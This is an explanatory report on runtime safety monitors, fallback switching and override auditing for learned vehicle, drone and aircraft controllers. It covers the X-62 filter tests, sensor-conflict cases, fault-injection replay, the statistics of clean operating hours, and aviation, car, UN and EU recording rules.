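Another way to limit a learned controller is to give it only one small decision. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, did this with a simulated race car that had to overtake a slower one. One conventional controller follows a planned racing line, and another uses lidar to steer towards free space. A trained network outputs a single number, α, between 0 and 1, and the car uses

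command = (1 − α) × racing-line command + α × free-space command

This α is a mixing weight, unrelated to the constant in the barrier condition. Hand-written rules clamp the steering and speed, let the network act only when another car is close ahead, and stop the car if the clearance is too small or the data are too old.

With normal lidar data, the car overtook successfully in all ten runs on a track it had not trained on. A conventional controller that simulates several steering angles and picks the best succeeded in nine runs and ran out of time in the other, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

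The team then added noise of 5 centimetres and a delay of 0.2 seconds, and replaced 30% of scans with the previous scan. They gave some forward beams false readings of an obstacle 10 centimetres away in 0%, 20% or 40% of scans, with 30 runs at each level. As these false readings became more common, the learned mix's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than the conventional controller's. The conventional controller failed mainly by running out of time or getting too close to the other car. Its checks used the lidar scan directly, so false readings could make a clear path look blocked.

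Elgouhary and El-Wakeel tested only one kind of manoeuvre. They also did not test the network separately from the smoothing and safety rules around it, so those rules may account for much of the advantage.

Mixing can also cause a collision that the clamps do not prevent. If one controller steers 10° left around an obstacle and the other steers 10° right, an equal mix drives straight into it. The stop rule is meant to catch such cases, but it relies on the same lidar.

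### A safety filter on a fighter jet

In September 2024, the US Air Force tested a filter based on barrier functions on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report the results. The untrusted controller in these tests was a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a fallback, a level 180° turn:

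command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

If λ is 0.25 and the pilot commands 4 g while the fallback commands 1 g, the aircraft gets 3.25 g. To set λ, the software predicts what would happen if the fallback took over immediately and finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when it is zero, so the fallback has full control by the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft.

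The filter completed all 14 tests over five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a restricted area, and let the pilot turn away from a limit freely. For the g-force limits, the software simply clamped the command between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured force exceeded those limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the model's.

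Two smaller problems were that the aircraft bounced gently when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and that the filter stepped in relatively far from the altitude floor. A more aggressive filter would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control. Fourteen successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%. The tests are good evidence that such a filter can stop bad commands on a real aircraft, but none of the tests described involved a faulty sensor.

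*Aero-VPA* (2026) compares the results of a drone with a learned controller with and without a set of runtime safety rules. On one mission, a version of the controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the rules, and in 20 and then 19 of 36 with them. The rules helped a lot, but the drone still failed almost half the time.

### When the monitor relies on the disputed sensor

A monitor can do little if it uses the same wrong estimate as the controller. HAKUTO-R's estimated altitude was near zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the Moon, so a monitor using that estimate would have detected almost nothing wrong with the landing.

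A smaller error can also make the monitor switch too late. If the drone's distance sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 5 metres, the monitor triggers the switch at 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, and the drone hits the wall at about 6.7 metres per second, even though the switching rule works as designed.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sha's group, analyses which information a monitor can safely take from the system it checks. The design adds a simple lidar-based detector to a learned driving network and brakes if the network misses an obstacle. The paper proves that the detector may use the network's lane markings, because finding lanes is independent of finding obstacles. The detector must not use anything the network's obstacle detection depends on, because one fault could then mislead both. Suppose such a fault makes the network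 miss an obstacle. If the miss makes the car's plan unsafe half the time, and the fault also misleads the detector half the time, the chance that the plan is unsafe and the car doesn't brake rises from zero to 25%.

By the same reasoning, the network and the detector should not share a sensor. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated car, both use lidar, and the analysis assumes that no sensor fails. They state this assumption and leave sensor faults to other methods, so their proof does not cover sensor conflict.

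ASTM F3269 deals with the problem by checking data before they reach the monitor or fallback. The checks can include range limits, consistency with known physical behaviour, and voting. Arbitration still happens, but in software that is easier to test. On the A321 from Bilbao, two frozen probes gave plausible readings and won the vote, so a monitor that relied only on plausibility checks and voting would have accepted their readings.

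A better solution is to give the monitor its own sensor, as Mobileye's separate channels could allow. Another is to choose a fallback that doesn't need the disputed reading. A car whose camera and radar disagree about an obstacle can brake to a stop without relying on either. A lander has no such fallback when its altitude readings conflict, because it needs to know its altitude to land safely.

### The cost of needless switching

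A monitor that steps in too often can make a machine useless. Bansal and colleagues simulated a car whose learned network missed a stationary obstacle, either in the car's own lane or in the next one. They ran each version ten times per scenario:

| Version | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With safety detector | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
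| With safety detector and lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The safety detector prevented every collision, but without the lane markings it usually stopped the car for an obstacle outside the car's path. With the markings, the car could often ease off the accelerator instead. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car never finished the route, because each run ended once it stopped. In a separate test with another planner, the safety layer passed on the obstacle's location so that the planner could steer around it, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

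Using lane markings in the safety detector also introduces a new risk. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, and each fault has a 50% chance of affecting any part that depends on it. The chance of an unsafe plan is then 75% without the safety detector, 50% with it, and 62.5% if it also uses the lane markings.

ASTM F3269 recommends that designers specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. The rate per check has to be very low because a monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even one false alarm per million checks would cause a needless switch about every 28 hours.

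The standard also advises designers to prevent frequent switching back and forth. In the drone example, the monitor could return control only after the drone has spent several seconds with at least 5 metres more than it needs. The monitor should also check that the original problem has gone. If the learned controller is still discounting the sensor that detects the wall, it may fly the drone straight back towards the wall.

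## How can overrides be audited, and what do regulators require?

A runtime monitor that works well can hide wrongful overrides, because the machine stops in time and nobody looks into why. To find these overrides, an auditor needs a record the controller made while running. After an accident, the same record can help show whether the controller was right to discount a sensor. Rules for cars and aircraft already call for records of crashes and failures, but a controller can discount a correct reading without causing either.

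### What a useful record holds

Take the robot from the previous section, whose radar puts a wall 10 metres away while its camera puts it at 16. If the learned controller discounts the radar, the robot's speed limit rises from 5 to 7.75 metres per second. A log entry for this override might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start and duration | 14:03:07.2, 0.4 seconds |
| Software version | 4.2.1 |
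| Raw readings at the start | Radar 10.0 m, camera 16.0 m |
| Raw readings at the end | Radar 7.2 m, camera 7.3 m |
| Distance travelled, from the wheels | 2.8 m |
| Normal weights | Radar 50%, camera 50% |
| Weights used | Radar 0%, camera 100% |
| Substitute used | Camera distance, with a largest possible error of 0.5 m |
| Command at the start | 7.75 m/s |
| Command without the override | 5.0 m/s |

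The raw sensor readings matter most in an audit. While the robot drove 2.8 metres, the distance measured by the radar fell by 2.8 metres and the distance measured by the camera fell by 8.7 metres. The camera was therefore almost certainly wrong at the start, and the override was wrongful. If the log recorded only the distance the controller used, an auditor would see a robot driving at a sensible speed towards a wall 16 metres away.

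The bottom two rows show how much the override mattered. An auditor with thousands of entries can sort them by the difference between the two commands and start with the largest. The controller can calculate the second command as it runs, or the auditor can calculate it later from the raw readings. If the network has a memory, the log must also include the memory's contents when the override began, because the same readings can lead to different commands depending on what came before them.

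With a learned gate, designers have to decide what counts as the start of an override. They could log every drop below half the gate's usual value, but this would miss discounting that happens elsewhere in the network. Comparing the two commands and logging any large difference would catch both, but it requires running the network twice.

Storage limits how much raw data a machine can keep. A single 2-megapixel camera produces about 180 megabytes of uncompressed video per second, while an entry like the one above takes about a kilobyte. A practical design would keep the last half minute of raw data, save it whenever an override begins, and store the short entries for much longer, because a failed sensor can cause trouble years later. The accelerometer that did so on Malaysia Airlines Flight 124 had failed four years before the flight.

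### Replay and fault injection

In a replay, an auditor feeds the recorded readings through the same software with one thing changed. If the auditor restores the radar to its normal weight, the robot's first command drops from 7.75 to 5 metres per second. The auditor can also remove the radar readings altogether. If the command stays at 7.75, the radar had no influence on it. If the command changes, the radar was affecting it by another route, even though its logged weight was zero.

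Replay is exact only until the commands diverge. At the lower speed, the robot would have been 8.2 metres from the wall after 0.4 seconds, not 7.2, so the recorded readings would no longer match its position. From then on, the auditor needs a simulator to generate new readings, and the result depends on how realistic they are. (Airbus combined recording and simulation in this way when it worked out which spikes could explain the elevator movements on Qantas 72.)

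The software must also behave the same way twice, which requires the same version, memory contents and timing. Even then, small differences in arithmetic between computers can change its behaviour. In an October 2026 paper for a UN working group, Japan raised concerns about the reproducibility of "end-to-end" driving networks and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the paper.

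Fault injection, which means corrupting a sensor on purpose, lets auditors test events that have not happened yet and so cannot be replayed. Because the auditors know which sensor is wrong, they can easily tell a justified override from a wrongful one.

| What the auditor does | What the controller should do | What a different response would be |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupts the radar | Discount the radar | Accepting a bad reading |
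| Corrupts the camera | Keep using the radar | A wrongful override, if it discounts the radar |
| Corrupts both in the same way | Slow down if other evidence conflicts | Failing to notice a common-cause fault |
| Corrupts nothing, but stages a rare real event | Keep using both | A wrongful override |

Testers could easily forget the test in the bottom row, since it involves no fault. HAKUTO-R's hand-written rule would have failed this test, because the lander's rangefinder correctly measured a real cliff.

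Someone outside the team that trained the controller should choose the faults used in an audit. The gate in the walking controller PROOF missed far more faults when they were unlike its training examples, and an auditor who reused those examples would not have discovered this.

### Counting wrongful overrides

Counts from normal operation show how often the controller is wrong in the conditions it actually meets. They require a way to establish the truth afterwards, such as a surveyed map, a bench test of the sensor, or later readings from closer to the object, and some cases will remain unclear even then.

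Suppose a fleet logs 200 overrides in 1,000 hours. Auditors find that 150 were justified and 30 were wrongful, and they can't settle the other 20. Between 15% and 25% of the overrides were therefore wrongful, or 30 to 50 per 1,000 hours. Leaving out the unclear cases would give a single figure of about 17%, which looks more precise than it is. The unclear cases may also be the hardest ones, where the controller is most likely to have been wrong.

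Auditors should sample the hours without overrides as well. Otherwise a controller could achieve a perfect record by never discounting anything, including broken sensors.

### Does a gate value explain a decision?

An investigator who finds a gate value of 0.03 for the radar in a log cannot conclude from this alone that the controller ignored the radar, because what the value means depends on how the network is built.

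PROOF's gate value can be taken literally because the gate is all-or-nothing and was learned from labelled faults. A closed gate shows that the image was excluded and gives some indication of why. ANYmal's gate is harder to interpret because the terrain map can also influence the network by a route that bypasses the gate. REAL's scaling does not indicate the camera's condition.

Even without such side routes, a small gate value does not always mean a small effect. A gate of 0.1 on a feature with a value of 200 passes on 20, while a gate of 0.9 on a feature with a value of 10 passes on 9.

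Language researchers have had a similar argument about attention, the weights many networks use to set how much each word counts. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that these weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce almost the same output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected that the earlier paper had altered the weights separately for each example, without showing that a trained network would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to produce alternative weights, those weights were less useful than the originals to a simpler model that relied on them. The original weights therefore contained real information about the task, but this doesn't show that they explain any particular decision. Both papers also deal with text, so they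 are only indirect evidence about a gate in a vehicle.

Auditors should treat a gate value as a hypothesis and test it with a replay. If forcing the radar's gate open lowers the command from 7.75 to 5 metres per second, the gate caused the difference. If the command barely changes, something else in the network discounted the radar.

To find out why the gate closed, the auditor runs more replays, changing one of the gate's inputs at a time. If the gate stays open when a burst of noise is removed from the radar data, the noise probably closed it. But an edited input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to the edit itself.

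### How many clean hours are enough?

Suppose wrongful overrides occur independently at an average rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

P(none) = e^(−rn)

If wrongful overrides occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A record of n hours without a wrongful override therefore supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that wrongful overrides happen less than once in ten million hours, a manufacturer needs 30 million hours without one. A thousand cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours.

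One wrongful override raises the requirement considerably:

| Wrongful overrides seen | Upper limit on the rate | Hours needed to show less than one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63 million |

These figures are optimistic in practice. If auditors notice only half of all wrongful overrides, the limit for a clean record doubles to 6/n. A thousand cars in the same snowstorm don't provide a thousand independent tests. A software update may also change how the network weights its sensors, so hours driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

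Testing only serious sensor conflicts can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose these conflicts occur once in 1,000 logged hours, and the controller discounts correct readings only during them. A rate of one wrongful override in ten million hours then allows one in 10,000 conflicts. By the same formula, 30,000 conflicts without a wrongful override would support that rate, and a team could stage many of them in simulation. This works only if the staged conflicts resemble the ones on the road. Schiaparelli's engineers also ran many simulations, but their model left out the parachute's pulsation.

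### Aircraft rules

US and European regulators sort aircraft system failures by their consequences and set a limit for each class. The figures come from guidance on a certification requirement known as 25.1309:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
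| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Regulators do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. By the 3/n formula, a manufacturer would have to fly three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate the lowest probability limit, one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers instead calculate these probabilities from the failure rates of individual parts.

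That method doesn't suit a learned gate. When a gate wrongly closes, no part has broken, so there is no failure rate to put into the calculation. For ordinary software, regulators require stricter development when an error could do more harm, rather than a probability of failure. For the most critical software, this includes tracing the code back to written requirements. An engineer can trace a 1.2-second timer to a requirement, but can't do so for any of the millions of individual numbers in a trained network.

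EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is working on rules to fill this gap. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A second notice, planned for 2026, is meant to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) was still presenting the 2025 notice, alongside a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper.

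The second issue of the concept paper, from 2024, already included an objective for applicants to record the data needed to explain a system's behaviour after a flight. That objective could cover overrides, though it doesn't mention them. If a network discounts an angle-of-attack probe, explaining the network's behaviour requires both the probe's reading and the weight the network gave it.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It is a process standard that covers how engineers develop and check a learned component, so it affects sensor overrides only indirectly, through the requirements and tests they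 write for that component.

EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents, includes a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. Several of the walking robots in earlier sections learned to weight their sensors by reinforcement learning, so the standard might not fully cover an aircraft controller built like them.

### Standards for cars

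Four standards cover most of the engineering work on automated cars. Manufacturers adopt them voluntarily unless a regulator or customer requires them.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken radar, and the checks that should detect the fault. For the most dangerous hazards, its target is less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. If a network discounts a working radar because of an unusual reflection, the problem fits better under ISO 21448, because nothing has broken.

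ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI, including the choice of training data and monitoring after release. UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous products to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It is the most relevant of the four to overrides, because the safety case has to cover how the product copes with degraded sensors.

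All four let the developer choose the arbitration method. A team could use them to justify keeping detailed override logs, or to justify an arbitration network that keeps no logs, as long as it can support its argument another way.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of UN Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within the six-month period ending in late January 2027.

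A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, serves countries such as the United States that don't use the UN approval system. Each country has to adopt it into its own law, though NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, monitoring in service and the manufacturer's safety management. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have that safety management audited and that vehicles must carry a data recorder. An approval authority could therefore ask how often a car wrongly discounts its sensors and whether the manufacturer has tested for this.

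A car's data recorder may not show that the controller overrode a sensor. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) has to log events such as switching the system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and starting a fallback. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also has to save the vehicle's movement and information from its sensors. The examples of events don't include discounting a sensor, so if a car discounts its radar for ten minutes and arrives safely, the recorder might have no record of it.

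What an audit can show also depends on how far back the saved data go. SAE International's recommended practice *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) suggests saving the five seconds before an event, because there was no evidence that a longer recording would change the outcome of a crash analysis. In the Tempe crash, a five-second recording would have missed the radar's and then the lidar's first detection of the woman, though it would have included most of the later changes of classification.

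A proposed amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the UN recorder to store images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after. That window would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, but it would miss the start of a long override, such as the A321's exclusion of its one working probe. Longer recordings help, but logging the start of each override as a separate entry would solve the problem with far less data.

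Governments are still working on the details. A new UN group responsible for the recorder is due to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and it has a January 2029 deadline for proposed amendments. Its topics include end-to-end AI. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on recording and reporting data. GlobalAutoRegs lists the papers for both.

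### What the EU recorder would show

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires such a vehicle to diagnose its own faults and to respond safely even to those that don't seriously affect its driving. The vehicle must record 17 kinds of occurrence, including emergency manoeuvres, collisions, lane changes and failures of the driving system. Each entry includes the date, time, position and software version, and a reason where appropriate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026.

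The 2022 list does not include a rejected or down-weighted sensor. What the recorder stores would depend on how the controller works:

| What happens | Likely entry under the 2022 list |
|---|---|
| The radar breaks and the software diagnoses it | System failure, with a description |
| A hand-written rule wrongly diagnoses a working radar as broken | System failure, with a false description |
| A learned gate discounts a working radar, and the car drives on | None |
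| The same, and the car then brakes hard to avoid a collision | Emergency operation, perhaps without the cause |

In the second case, the record would contain the controller's diagnosis but not the readings behind it, so it would mislead an investigator who trusted it. The third case leaves no record, so nobody could count such overrides across a fleet.

The timestamps are also accurate only to within one second. The entries must show the order of events, but not the exact intervals between them. An investigator in Tempe could have used these timestamps to confirm that the software recognised the danger before it sounded the alert, but not that a full second passed in between.

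Ordinary cars carry simpler event data recorders for crashes. The Netherlands proposed in September 2026 that these recorders should record failure states and report when a sensor's limitations affect the data, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would help investigators judge the recorded values, but a working sensor whose readings the software had discounted would probably not count as a failure.

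### The EU AI Act

The AI Act appears to require the kind of log an auditor would want. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those that help identify when the system may present a risk. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can request them. Article 12 doesn't mention sensors, but a wrongful override would be a natural event to log.

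But the duty doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft. The Act lists them in Section B of Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to them. The EU has to bring in the other requirements through those laws. EASA's proposal is an example.

Amendments in 2026 extended this treatment to machinery, which includes many robots. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU adopted the final text on 29 June. The amendments came into force in July. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Commission must transfer the relevant requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments also delayed the high-risk duties for products still directly under the Act by a year, to August 2028. What a warehouse robot must log,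 if anything, therefore depends on rules the Commission has not yet written.

### Who can see the records

Even a complete log is of limited use if only the manufacturer can read it. EU rules for automated vehicles require the data to be protected against tampering and readable through a standard port, but other laws determine who may have them. If an investigator retrieves these data together with the crash recorder's, they must not include the date or anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes similar provisions for the UN recorder. Users can see on the car's display when the automated system was on or off, but privacy rules restrict access to the exact times.

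| Rule | Does it address discounting a sensor? | Can outsiders see the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failure classes | Indirectly, through the consequences | Rarely. Investigators publish extracts after accidents |
| EASA's AI proposals | Indirectly, through explanation and recording | Not settled |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Indirectly, through development | Development evidence normally goes to the regulator, not the public |
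| ISO 26262 | Indirectly, when a sensor or its electronics fail | No general right |
| ISO 21448 | Indirectly, when nothing has failed | No general right |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Indirectly, through training and monitoring | No general right |
| UL 4600 | Indirectly, through the safety case | Assessors can, the public has no general right |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Indirectly, through the safety case and crash data | Partly, within privacy law |
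| EU rules for automated vehicles | Indirectly, through the diagnosis of faults | Partly, as other laws allow |
| EU AI Act logging | Not at all for cars and aircraft, indirectly for other high-risk systems | Authorities can, on request |

Privacy is a good reason to restrict positions and times, which can reveal where someone lives, but a weaker one to withhold totals. A manufacturer could publish the number of overrides per million kilometres, the share its auditors found wrongful and the share they could not settle, without identifying any driver. Outsiders would still have to trust the manufacturer's classification, unless an independent auditor could replay a random sample of the log entries.
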